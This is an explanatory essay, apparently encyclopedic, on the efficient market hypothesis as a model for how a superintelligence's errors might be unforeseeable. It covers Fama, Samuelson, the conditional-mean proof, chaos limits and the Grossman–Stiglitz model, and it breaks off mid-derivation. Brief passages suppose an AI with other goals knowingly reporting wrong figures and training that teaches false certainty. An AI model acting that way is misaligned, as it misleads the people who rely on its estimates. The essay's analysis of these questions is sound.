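# Efficient markets as a model for a superintelligence that predicts better than people

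## Efficient prices and what they are meant to show about a superintelligence

The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the claim in financial economics that the prices of shares and other traded assets reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably earn excess returns by using it. Excess returns are those above what investors normally earn for bearing the same risk. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have borrowed the hypothesis to describe superintelligence, an AI system that would think and plan better than any person in practically every area. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long argued that such a system could be catastrophic, has done most to develop the comparison.

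The comparison is attractive because it allows some reasoning about a mind that nobody can imitate. Anyone who could work out what a superintelligence would conclude about a hard question would be as capable as the system itself. Similarly, most people do not know what a company will be worth next month, but they can still conclude that they have no good reason to think today's share price is too high or too low. Yudkowsky proposes the same attitude towards a superintelligence's estimates, and a related one towards its actions.

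### How trading takes errors out of a price

People buy more of a thing when it is cheap and offer more of it for sale when it is expensive. Economists call the price at which the two amounts match the market price, whether or not it is fair. This explains nearly everything about the price of bread. Most people who buy a share, though, care about its dividends and what they can sell it for later, so what they will pay today depends on what they expect. The share's price therefore works as an estimate of its future value, although no single person made that estimate.

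Suppose a share trades at $50 and a trader learns something that implies it is worth $60. Her orders use up the cheapest offers first, so the price climbs as she buys. She stops near $60, when buying more would no longer earn her a profit. John Cochrane, a finance economist, describes this process in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* as a natural result of competition, provided newcomers can enter the market fairly freely and information costs little.

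Most people who think they have spotted an error in a price are too late, because other traders have already corrected it. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he enjoyed Super Mario Bros. The people who sell to him at that price have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had known of the game and the share had stood at a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would have rushed to buy and raised the price. Traders can make only a limited amount of money from each piece of knowledge, because their trades correct the price.

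Traders' ability to correct prices depends on liquidity and short selling. A market is liquid when it has enough buyers and sellers for a trader to deal in large amounts quickly at close to the quoted price. Liquidity makes small errors worth finding: a 1 percent mispricing is worth $100 to someone who can trade $10,000 of a share and $1 million to someone who can trade $100 million. Short selling means selling a borrowed asset and later buying it back to return to the lender, which makes a profit if the price has fallen. The initial sale adds to supply and pushes the price down, so people who think an asset is overpriced can correct the error, just as people who think it is underpriced can by buying.

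Where investors cannot short an asset, it can stay overpriced. Yudkowsky shows this in his online book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) with an imaginary town called Boomville, where 10,000 houses are for sale. Some 20,000 people believe that house prices there can only rise, while 10,000 hedge fund managers see that the local oil business may collapse. The managers cannot short a house, so they stay away, and the 20,000 optimists bid against one another until the price drives half of them out. The managers know the price is too high, but only people who already own a house there can profit from knowing this, by selling. Any investor could buy an underpriced house, so Boomville has plenty of bad deals and few bargains. A price is *inexploitable* if people cannot profit from the errors they notice in it, so an inexploitable price can still be wrong, as it is in Boomville.

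### Fama's three forms

The classic statement of the hypothesis comes from the economist Eugene Fama's survey *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which defines a market as efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Fama sorted the existing tests by the kind of information they examined, and textbooks have since turned his categories into three versions of the claim. In the weak form, nobody can earn excess returns by studying past prices. In the semi-strong form, nobody can earn them by using any public information, such as annual earnings announcements. In the strong form, nobody can earn them even by using information that the rest of the market lacks.

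Fama found no important evidence against the first two forms and only limited evidence against the third, the strong form. He called the full hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. The strong form has the clearest problem. Cochrane points out in his article for Chicago Booth that share prices usually jump when inside information comes out, which they would not do if they already reflected it. Cochrane and Moskowitz think the three forms get too much attention, and they say in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance* that the catalog of forms was not the key contribution of Fama's 1970 paper.

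More useful for the comparison with a superintelligence is the formula behind them. Write r for the return on a share over the next period, Φ for some body of information available now, and E(r | Φ) for the return that investors should expect given that information. The surprise z is the difference between the two:

z = r − E(r | Φ), with E(z | Φ) = 0.

The second equation is the hypothesis that, given Φ, the surprise averages zero. The surprise on a given day may be of any size, in either direction. To test the hypothesis, an economist must also specify the normal expected return, which requires a theory of how investors price risk. Fama acknowledged that a test therefore depends on that theory as well as on the market. The same problem affects the statistical evidence on anomalies, the patterns in past returns that standard models of risk do not explain.

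### What nobody can predict is the average

People often take "unpredictable" to mean that nothing can be known about a price's next move. Yudkowsky's example in *Inadequate Equilibria* shows why this is wrong. A share has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10, a 20 percent chance of falling by $15, and a 50 percent chance of staying where it is. The average change is

0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 + 0.5 × $0 = $3 − $3 = $0.

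Someone who knows these odds knows that the price will most likely not move, and that if it does, the move will be large and will be upward three times out of five. A forecaster who predicts a rise will therefore be right about the direction of most moves, but buying the share still earns nothing on average because the falls, though rarer, are larger than the rises. Short selling it earns nothing on average either.

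The same arithmetic helps explain why the stock market rises on most days. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a high probability of a small rise may balance a low probability of a larger fall, with inflation adding a little to prices in dollar terms. The arithmetic also explains why economists distrust a record of steady small profits. A trader who sells options, which oblige him to pay out if a price moves far enough, may collect fees for months and then lose everything in one bad week.

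The average change is not exactly zero in practice, because investors dislike risk and demand a risk premium, an extra average return, for holding a risky asset. Econlib's encyclopedia entry on efficient markets notes that economists later recognized this, and that the theory allows for an expected price rise as compensation. The premium adds up over decades, but at 5 percent a year it is only about 0.02 percent per trading day, so over short periods "the best guess for tomorrow's price is today's price" is very nearly correct.

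Cochrane stresses that an efficient market can crash, as long as nobody could have predicted the crash. Such a market reflects available information but need not foresee the future. He would count steady, risk-free profits as a clear rejection of the efficient market hypothesis.

### The comparison stated exactly

The most careful definitions are in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material. An agent is *efficient relative to someone* in a given domain if that person cannot predict the direction of any error it makes there. The article applies this idea separately to an agent's beliefs and to its actions.

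An agent has *epistemic efficiency* relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict a directional bias in its estimates. It has *instrumental efficiency* if the observer cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's own goals better. An instrumentally efficient agent may do things that people find pointless or horrible, but they could not show it a better way to achieve its goals. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes such an agent as a device that checks the future consequences of every possible output and always produces the one that serves its goal best.

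The standard illustration of epistemic efficiency is an estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. A superintelligence would not get the number exactly right, because that would require a finer measurement of the Sun's mass than any instrument is likely to provide. Its error might be large, but a person could not predict whether the estimate would be too high or too low. Suppose someone expects it to guess 10 percent too low because hydrogen atoms are very light and it may forget to allow for that. The system can also know that the atoms are light and make any correction this calls for, which removes the person's reason to expect a low answer.

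An investor looking at a share price is in the same state of ignorance, partly for the same reasons. In both cases, the observer's argument for an error is available to whatever produces the estimate. Outsiders get paid for correcting a market's price, whereas a single mind has to think of the consideration itself and give it the right weight. Arbital's article says explicitly that this requires the agent to always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a human or a human institution uses. If the truth sometimes lay among hypotheses that people could entertain but the agent could not, people would sometimes predict better than the agent. The mathematical argument that a better-informed predictor's errors cannot be foreseen bears on whether enough intelligence guarantees this condition, and on what follows if it does.

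Yudkowsky's comparison covers only the short-term prices of heavily traded assets, where liquidity is high and short selling is usually possible. According to Arbital's article, anyone who claims a reliable ability to predict 10 percent changes in the prices of S&P 500 companies (500 of the largest listed American firms) over one month is mistaken. This claim is weaker than Fama's. It leaves room for small predictable drifts, and it does not cover houses, startups or the price of a share in twenty years. It also allows for exceptions. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who made good money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices, and they cite Warren Buffett, who made $12 billion in six years from an investment in Bank of America. They reply that Buffett was right about one company among a great many. Someone who knew much better than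 the market about most shares would become extremely rich very quickly, and nobody does.

### Relative to whom?

Each of these definitions describes a relation between an agent and an observer rather than a perfect agent, so the same agent can be efficient relative to one observer but not to another. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, plays efficiently relative to nearly everybody but not relative to Stockfish, a far stronger chess program. Today's stock market may be efficient relative to an amateur investor but not to the best hedge funds or to an executive who secretly knows about a merger. Presumably it would not be efficient relative to a superintelligence.

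Economists also have relative definitions of efficiency. Fama's formula defines it relative to a body of information, Φ, and leaves out the investor's skill. He came close to including skill when he wrote that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them can consistently make better judgments of the information than those reflected in prices. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines efficiency in terms of ability, calling a market efficient with respect to a given amount of memory or computing time if no strategy that stays within that amount can make a profit.

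They prove that this makes a difference with a simple example. A price goes up or down by 1 at random on each of the first two days. On the third day it goes up by 1 if the first two moves were in the same direction and down by 1 if they weren't. Then the cycle starts again with new random moves. A trader who remembers only the previous day's move can't use it to predict the next one, because each move is independent of the one before. A trader who remembers the last two days predicts every third move correctly. The construction extends to any length of memory, so for every trader there is a market that looks purely random to her but in which someone who remembers one more day can regularly profit.

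In the model of Hasanhodzic and colleagues, a trader with a short memory who corrects one error can also create another that she cannot see. Such traders move the price when they trade on the patterns they can see. In some of the markets, this creates a bubble or lets a trader with a longer memory make more profit than the original market offered.

An observer may also fail to predict prices because the computation is too hard, rather than because the market is cleverer. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) proves that working out from a market's present state whether it will reach a particular future state is, in general, PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists conjecture that the computation needed for such problems grows exponentially with the length of the input. Traders could then have all the past prices and still extract nothing useful from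 them. This result about the general case does not establish that ordinary price forecasts are this hard. If they were, a superintelligence would face the same barrier, and people would learn less from the unpredictability of prices about what it is like to face a superior mind.

### From the Arbital article to the 2025 book

Yudkowsky wrote about efficient markets well before he defined efficient agents. His post "Markets are Anti-Inductive" dates from 26 February 2009. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Markets are Anti-Inductive*, part of a series that reintroduced his old posts, it was about how exploitable regularities of the past should stop being exploitable. The Arbital article later applied the idea to minds and supplied the definitions, using the familiar example of markets to explain efficient agents.

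*Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when an individual can hope to do better than the institutions around him, uses nearly the same example as Arbital, a superintelligence estimating the Sun's hydrogen, but uses it to explain what economists mean by an efficient price rather than the other way around. This is harmless as teaching, but it means that neither text offers the example as independent evidence that markets or superintelligences are efficient. The book also suggests perhaps calling the concept "relative efficiency", and it distinguishes efficient prices from those that are only inexploitable, like Boomville's.

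The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) replaces the superintelligence in the hydrogen example with aliens whose science is thousands of years ahead, and it adopts "relative efficiency" as the general term. Yudkowsky and Soares also complain there that the word "efficient" leads people to suppose economists think markets are wise or just. The two believe "inexploitable prices hypothesis" would have caused less confusion.

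The preferred name has its own drawback. Boomville's house prices are inexploitable in the sense used in *Inadequate Equilibria*, yet any informed person can foresee which way they are wrong. If a superintelligence were inexploitable only in this sense, people might know that it was making a mistake but be unable to gain by it. The hydrogen example requires that they cannot foresee the mistake at all. In a liquid market with short selling, inexploitability and efficiency nearly coincide, because people who foresee an error can also profit from it. That may be why the supplement can use the words interchangeably. Elsewhere a price can be inexploitable without being efficient, and efficiency is the property that the comparison is meant to attribute to a superintelligence.

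### What the comparison is for

Yudkowsky and Soares use the idea mostly to answer people who predict that a superintelligent machine will fail through a mistake those people can already see. Such critics might expect the machine to be too logical to understand love or self-sacrifice, or to pursue its aim by a clumsy method that leaves time to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a supposedly brilliant AI tries to destroy life on Earth by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. Much of the audience could think of a more effective plan, and GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, could too when Yudkowsky and Soares asked it to improve on Ultron's.

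Arbital's article explains the reply using a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone says that it would follow strategy X, and a listener can think of a strategy Y that leads to more paperclips. The listener should conclude that the machine will not choose X, but not that it will choose Y, since it may know a strategy better than either. If it does choose X, then Y had a flaw she missed or X works better than she thought. A weak chess player treats a surprising move by a champion in a similar way. Moving from estimates to actions raises further difficulties, though, because a market price doesn't involve a choice among plans.

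Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a moderately better chess player still makes blunders that the weaker player correctly recognizes. An apparent mistake should make the observer doubt his own analysis only when the gap in ability is large enough. The reply therefore works against someone who already grants that the machine is superintelligent but assumes it would make an obvious mistake. It doesn't answer someone who doubts that a particular AI system is that capable, because the definition of superintelligence doesn't specify which systems meet it.

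The article also uses the concept to argue against the claim that corporations are already superintelligences and equally dangerous ones. Share prices often rise when a company dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had considered a mistake for years. The investors could foresee the company's error but couldn't profit by correcting it, so it persisted. Corporations therefore don't meet the definition of efficiency relative to the people who watch them.

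One commenter on the article thought this missed the point of the corporate analogy. The commenter argued that people usually talk about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind once a system is "smarter in every way". On this view, efficiency is sufficient for many interesting consequences but necessary for almost none. The objection has some weight, since a machine with visible blind spots could still do great harm. Someone replied on the same page that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that it is a short answer to people who attribute to a powerful AI a belief or plan that a human could improve on. They also conceded that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires.

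## The mathematical argument that a better-informed predictor's errors cannot be foreseen

Part of the claim about epistemic efficiency is a theorem of probability. If a predictor knows everything that an observer knows, and reports the average value that its knowledge implies, the observer has no reason to expect its estimate to be too high rather than too low. The proof is short and applies to minds, markets and thermometers, but it is difficult to decide whether a real predictor satisfies its assumptions.

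### The average of a better estimate

Let X be an unknown quantity, such as the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Let I stand for everything the predictor knows and J for everything the observer knows. Suppose the predictor reports the conditional mean m = E(X | I), which is the average of X over all the possibilities that I leaves open, weighted by their probabilities. Its error is then X − m. Suppose also that I contains J, so the predictor knows everything the observer knows and perhaps more.

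The error that the observer should expect is

E(X − m | J) = E(X | J) − E(m | J).

The last term is the observer's expectation of what the predictor will report. By the law of iterated expectations, averaging a better-informed estimate over everything the observer doesn't know gives the observer's own estimate:

E(m | J) = E(E(X | I) | J) = E(X | J).

The two terms on the right of the first equation are therefore equal, and E(X − m | J) = 0.

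A die roll shows why the law of iterated expectations holds. Suppose the predictor is told only whether the number is even or odd. It reports 4 if the number is even, the average of 2, 4 and 6, and 3 if it is odd, the average of 1, 3 and 5. An observer who is told nothing gives each report a probability of one half, so he expects the report to be 3.5 on average, which is also his own estimate of the roll. He knows that the error will be −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, but he can't tell whether the report will be too high or too low.

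An observer who sees the report should replace his own estimate of X with the predictor's estimate, m. The report is part of what the predictor knows, so adding it to J leaves J inside I, and m is then the observer's best estimate of X.

The derivation uses the same E for both parties, so it assumes that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information.

### An example with numbers

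Suppose X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each signal equals X plus independent bell-curve noise, also of variance 1. The conditional mean of X given n signals is their sum divided by n + 1. The 1 is there because the starting estimate of 0 counts as much as one signal.

An AI sees one signal, s1 = 1.2, and reports 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. An observer who knows only s1 also computes 0.6, so he expects the AI's error to be zero on average. If the AI also sees a second signal, s2, that the observer can't see, it will report (1.2 + s2) / 3. He expects s2 to be 0.6 on average, so he still expects a report of 0.6. The report could be 0.1 or 1.1, and he has no reason to think either more likely.

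He can foresee the AI's error if he has a signal that the AI lacks. Suppose the AI knows only s1 = 1.2, and he knows both s1 and s3 = 3. His estimate is (1.2 + 3) / 3 = 1.4, so he expects the AI's report of 0.6 to be too low by 0.8. He doesn't need to be smarter than the AI, since both have calculated correctly.

### Samuelson's proof about prices

The economist Paul Samuelson used the same step in 1965 to explain why prices in a competitive market are hard to predict. His *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* concerns futures contracts, in which people agree now on the price of a commodity to be delivered later. The historian Thomas Delcey explains the argument in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis* and suggests that Samuelson had it by the late 1950s but hesitated to publish something so simple.

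Let P be the price of wheat on the delivery date, and let Y0 and Y1 be the prices of the futures contract today and tomorrow. On the delivery date the contract must cost P, or traders could make a certain profit from the difference. Before then nobody knows P. Samuelson assumes that competition leads traders to bid the contract to the mean of P given what they know:

Y0 = E(P | I0) and Y1 = E(P | I1).

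Traders will know tomorrow everything they know today and probably a little more, so I1 contains I0. The law of iterated expectations then gives

E(Y1 | I0) = E(E(P | I1) | I0) = E(P | I0) = Y0.

Today's price is the best forecast of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A trader today wondering how tomorrow's market will price an asset is like an observer wondering what a superintelligence will say.

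The economist Stephen LeRoy (1990) explains in *Capital Market Efficiency* that if a body of information cannot predict returns, no part of it can either, but an investor with better information than the market's could find profitable trades. His version also assumes that investors are indifferent to risk, which removes the risk premium. He points out that dividends can be partly predictable even when returns are not. If everyone expects a company to raise its dividend, the share price already reflects the increase, so shareholders earn no unusual return when it comes. Similarly, people can know a great deal about X, and about what a superintelligence will say about X, without being able to foresee its error.

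Samuelson assumed that the price equals the conditional mean. His economic reason was competition among traders, but his proof doesn't establish the assumption, and he wrote that his result "does not prove that actual competitive markets work well." The theorem about predictors has the same limit. It covers any machine that reports the conditional mean, but we need evidence about a particular machine to know whether it does.

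A worse predictor can also make unpredictable errors. Delcey notes that Samuelson's model makes the price strictly equal to the value it estimates, whereas in Fama's 1965 account the two are equal only on average, because traders overreact to news as often as they underreact. An AI could make similar errors if it reported its signal, 1.2, without allowing for noise. Before seeing the report, an observer couldn't tell whether it would be too high or too low. After seeing 1.2, he would know that the best estimate was 0.6 and that the report was probably too high. Errors of this kind are therefore unpredictable only to people who haven't seen the estimate.

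### The proof posted under the Arbital article

A reader of the Arbital article on efficiency posted an argument in the comments that reaches the same conclusion without formulas. It has two premises. An AI will not knowingly be biased, since it would correct any bias that it knew of. And predicting the errors that remain in one's own predictions is a task like any other, so a superintelligence is by definition better at it than people are. Suppose, then, that a person can foresee an error in a superintelligence's estimate. The superintelligence can foresee it too and would already have corrected it, which contradicts the supposition. (The comment's last line concludes the opposite, evidently by a slip.)

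The premise about bias is true of any predictor that reports m, the conditional mean of X given its information I, because E(X − m | I) = 0. It is less certain to hold for a real system, which has to estimate that mean by some procedure. Noticing a bias is easier than correcting it well. A forecaster who learns that her estimates have been 10 percent too low on average may start adding 10 percent to ones that were already right. The premise also assumes that the system tries to report accurately. An AI with other goals might knowingly give people a wrong figure.

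For the contradiction to work, the premise about predicting errors must mean that a superintelligence foresees every one of its errors that anybody can foresee. Being better than people at this task on the whole is not enough, because it could still miss an error that one person happens to know about. It must therefore know everything that people know about its errors, which is the condition that I contains J. The two premises together amount to the assumptions of the theorem, and the argument gives no additional reason to believe them. It does help show what a superintelligence would have to be like. But the argument relies mostly on the word "definitionally", so someone who doubts that a powerful system would meet the definition can accept every step and still doubt that the conclusion applies to that system.

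### Where the result fails

Private information matters less as the predictor learns more. If the AI has n signals that include s1 but not s3, the earlier observer, who has s1 = 1.2 and s3 = 3, expects its report to be too low by 1.6 / (n + 1) before he sees it. The AI's typical error (its root mean squared error) is 1 / √(n + 1), so the error he expects shrinks faster than the typical error as n grows.

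| Signals the AI has | Error the observer foresees | AI's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 0.016 | 0.10 |

With one signal, the AI makes a mistake that the person can see clearly, partly because 3 is an unusually high reading. With 99 signals, the AI is still not strictly efficient relative to him, but the error he can foresee is small even compared with its ordinary errors. This supports a weaker form of Yudkowsky's claim, that people may foresee tiny errors but not large ones.

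The theorem doesn't cover people who already know the answer. A woman who has counted the spoons in her kitchen drawer can foresee the error in a superintelligence's estimate of their number, unless it has also learned the number. People have this kind of advantage mostly about themselves and their surroundings, and hardly at all about the Sun. The theorem also doesn't account for the effort of gathering information, and a superintelligence might not find learning the number of spoons worth the effort.

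A predictor can fail even when it has all the data an observer has. For example, a machine might print heads and tails alternately, while the predictor assumes that each result is independent of the one before, with some unknown probability of heads. Whether it has seen a thousand results or a million, it puts the probability of heads next time at one half. An observer who has thought of alternation gets every result right. The predictor's arithmetic is correct, but it cannot consider the true hypothesis, so more data will not help. Arbital rules out this failure by requiring that the predictor can learn models as good as people's.

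The requirement might be easier to meet than it sounds. For each human forecaster, a predictor could include the hypothesis that whatever she predicts will happen, and give that hypothesis more weight as her predictions succeed. It would then learn from anyone who had noticed the alternation and said so, but people who kept their theories to themselves would still have an advantage.

Disagreement about probabilities alone doesn't show that anyone has foreseen an error. Suppose the observer thinks that X has mean 2 rather than 0, and that he and the AI both see s1 = 1.2. He computes 1.6 and expects the AI's estimate of 0.6 to be too low by 1.0. But if quantities of this sort actually average 0, his corrections will make the estimates worse. The gap between the two estimates shrinks to 2 / (n + 1) with n shared signals, so evidence eventually settles a disagreement like this one, but it never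 settles the case of the alternating machine, because the predictor assigned the truth a probability of zero.

Limits on computation cause a different failure, because the conditional mean is defined as if the predictor already knew everything that follows from its knowledge. Suppose a predictor is asked whether 2,147,483,647 is prime. About one number in 21 of that size is prime, so a predictor with no time to calculate may reasonably say 5 percent. Someone who has done the calculation knows that the number is prime, as Leonhard Euler proved in 1772, and can foresee that 5 percent is far too low. Yet neither has any evidence that the other lacks. Uncertainty about what follows from one's own knowledge is called logical uncertainty, and it requires a different kind of formal model. A superintelligence could avoid this failure with limited computing power, but it would have to use that power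 on each question at least as well as people have used theirs, and people have spent centuries on some questions.

Finally, a predictor may know the right answer and report something else because its training rewarded something other than accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in the If Anyone Builds It supplement. Suppose developers reward an AI in proportion to the probability that it assigned to whatever happened, and it thinks one outcome is 80 percent likely. If it reports 100 percent for that outcome, its average reward is 0.8. If it honestly reports 80 and 20 percent, its average reward is

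0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

(The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) This training teaches the AI to claim certainty. Anyone who knows the reward rule can foresee that the AI's 100 percent forecasts will sometimes be wrong, even if the AI has far better evidence.

Developers can avoid this by rewarding the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. If the AI thinks an outcome is 80 percent likely and reports a probability q, its average reward is 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q), which peaks at −0.50 when q = 0.8. Reporting 99 percent lowers the average to −0.93, and the penalty for claiming certainty and being wrong is infinite. Yudkowsky and Soares add that only the logarithm both rewards honesty and gives the same total whether the sky and the ground are covered in one question or two.

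A rule that rewards honesty may still reward reporting the wrong number. A predictor should report the median to minimize the average size of its errors, and the mean to minimize their average square. If a project has a 60 percent chance of no overrun and a 40 percent chance of overrunning by $10 million, the median overrun is zero and the mean is $4 million. A predictor that reported the median for such projects would be right 60 percent of the time, but everyone could foresee that its estimates would be $4 million too low on average.

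Developers use the logarithmic rule to train language models to predict text. They then usually train the models further, with rewards for answers that people rate highly or that complete a task. Those rewards don't necessarily favor honest probabilities, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimates such a model states in conversation are well calibrated. Researchers would have to measure their calibration directly.

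### Who corrects the errors

A market and a superintelligence could both satisfy the theorem, but in different ways. Samuelson's assumption about information holds in a liquid market because people trade on what they know. A trader who learned s1 and s3 would push the price in the example from 0.6 to about 1.4. Nobody earns anything by bringing s3 to a superintelligence, so it has to have the signal already or look for it.

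Newcomers can also bring a market hypotheses that its traders lack. If every trader believed that the alternating machine was random, one outsider who thought of alternation could make a fortune betting on it, and her bets would move the price. A single mind that has not thought of alternation has to come up with the idea itself or listen to someone who has.

A single mind has some advantages over a market because it can correct an estimate without capital, borrowed shares or a willing buyer. A forecaster who thought Boomville's houses overpriced could write down a lower number.

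Assuming that people forecast well does not explain how they come to do so. In *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, Robert Lucas (1978) treated rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities, as a description of the outcome of learning, not the process. He thought a separate theory was needed to explain what leads an economy to that outcome. For markets, the obvious candidate is the profit motive.

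The nearest equivalent in a trained AI system is the training score. Each time the system predicts badly, training adjusts the numbers inside it in the direction that would have made the prediction better. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this in the If Anyone Builds It supplement when they argue that good predictors converge. There is only one reality to predict, so two minds that start with the same information should make increasingly similar predictions as they improve. More computing power and data may also remove a particular mistake without anyone identifying it.

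However, a training procedure needs the outcome, or at least a rating, before it can correct an error, whereas a trader who foresees an error corrects the price before anyone knows the outcome. Training improves the system on questions that developers can score, and the improvement reaches other questions only if the system generalizes well. The supplement's argument is therefore strongest for predictions like the next word of a text, which a developer can check billions of times, and weakest for predictions like the effects of a new policy over fifty years, because no one has scored many of that kind.

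A sufficiently capable system might notice on its own that its estimates ran too high on questions it could check, and correct for this on questions it couldn't. But the supplement also says that good prediction takes planning, because a predictor must decide which experiments to run and even which thoughts to think. A system with goals would presumably put its effort where accuracy served those goals. Its estimates might then be very hard to improve on in matters that affected its plans, but less reliable elsewhere.

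### Unbeatable and accurate are different things

An estimate can be very inaccurate even though nobody can foresee its error. In the example above, an AI with no signals would report 0, with a typical error of 1, and an observer who also had no signals could not tell whether 0 was too high or too low. Efficiency depends on whether the observer knows something relevant that the AI doesn't, while accuracy depends on how much uncertainty is left, some of which may be impossible for anybody to remove.

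The best-known argument for such a limit on superintelligence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, considers a superintelligence whose cognitive ability, memory and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. The argument concerns chaotic systems, such as weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are fairly accurate for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on local climate records.

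In a companion piece, Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead a pinball's path can be predicted. Each time the ball hits a disk on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom grows to about two centimeters, as large as the disks. A thousandfold improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Nobody can launch a pinball with better than atomic precision, so a passive observer could not predict the thirteenth bounce, however intelligent they were.

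None of this contradicts the theorem. If asked for the temperature in Paris on a day three months from now, a superintelligence would presumably give something close to the seasonal average, and so would a person with an almanac. The person could not foresee the direction of the superintelligence's error, but the superintelligence would hardly be more accurate. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often it rains, but they expect even this advantage to shrink in systems whose statistics change unpredictably.

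They conclude more broadly that intelligence becomes much less useful where prediction fails. They suggest that the human brain may be chaotic enough to make people harder to manipulate, though they say the relevant questions are partly unsolved. This part of the argument drew the strongest replies. Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that good players don't need to predict the thirteenth bounce, because they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the disks. Heninger says much the same in a note to his piece. One commenter quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired. Another reply gives the example of experimental fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold extremely chaotic plasma in place.

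*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if chaos made planning impossible for a superintelligence, it would make planning impossible for people too, yet people plan successfully all the time. The argument from chaos would work only if people had already found nearly all the regularity there is to find, and nobody has shown this.

These replies do not refute Heninger's calculation, and one reviewer who thought the pinball piece misleading accepted its mathematics. They show that a limit on estimates need not limit what an agent can achieve to the same degree, because the agent can steer towards the parts of the world it can predict. Steering is also limited, because control over a chaotic system requires ongoing intervention, as one commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* noted. A superintelligence that nudged the weather and then lost contact with it would, within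 a couple of weeks, have nothing better than climate averages to predict it with.

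## The Grossman–Stiglitz model: prices cannot reflect everything when information is costly

Samuelson's proof starts from a price that already equals the average value implied by everything traders know. But traders know things only because someone has visited factories, read accounts or built forecasting models, and this work costs money. If prices reflected all the results of this work, anyone could look up the price and do as well as the people who had paid for the research. Nobody would then pay for research, and there would be no results for prices to reflect. But if nobody paid, a single trader who did some research would know more than the market and could profit from it, so somebody would pay.

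The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz resolved this paradox with a model in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In the model, prices reveal part of what researchers know but leave out just enough for the research to pay for itself. The model also determines how much is left out.

### Who pays, and what the others can read

The model has two assets. A safe one turns each dollar into R dollars. A risky one, which can be thought of as a share, pays

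u = θ + ε.

Here θ is something, such as the state of a company's order book, that a trader can find out in advance by paying a cost c. The term ε stands for all the accidents that happen later, which nobody can find out in advance. The two are independent, and both follow bell curves.

All traders are alike at the start, and each decides whether to pay c. The informed traders see θ. The uninformed see only the share's price, P, but they have watched the market long enough to know how prices and payoffs usually go together, and they use the price as a clue to θ. The traders' dislike of risk is a number, a, which doesn't change as they get richer. Each trader then wants to hold this many shares:

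informed: (θ − RP) / (a × Var(ε))

uninformed: (E(u | P) − RP) / (a × Var(u | P))

The top of each fraction is the gain the trader expects over putting the same money in the safe asset. The bottom is the risk she still faces, multiplied by her aversion to risk. Informed traders face less remaining risk, so they take larger positions for the same expected gain.

If only θ moved the price, uninformed traders could work out θ exactly from it. Grossman and Stiglitz prevent this by letting the supply of shares per trader, x, vary at random. For example, some people sell because they need cash, which is unrelated to the company's value. Uninformed traders can't observe x, so when they see a high price they can't tell whether θ is high or shares are scarce. Economists call this random variation noise.

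Let λ be the fraction of traders who are informed. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that there is a price at which demand equals supply, and that watching this price is equivalent to watching the quantity

w = θ − (a × Var(ε) / λ) × (x − average x).

The second term is the noise that obscures θ. It shrinks as more traders become informed, because their combined trading responds more to θ. Grossman and Stiglitz measure the *informativeness* of the price by the squared correlation between the price and θ. It is 0 if the price contains no information about θ and 1 if traders can infer θ exactly from the price.

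The last step determines λ. If informed traders end up better off after paying c, more people will pay; if they end up worse off, fewer will. The market settles where both groups do equally well, which happens when

c = (1 / 2a) × ln( Var(u | P) / Var(u | θ) ).

The right-hand side is what the information is worth to a trader who can already see the price. It depends on how much risk she faces knowing only the price, compared with how much she would face knowing θ. Write n for the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, which measures the quality of the information for sale. Rearranging the condition gives the model's main result:

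informativeness = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

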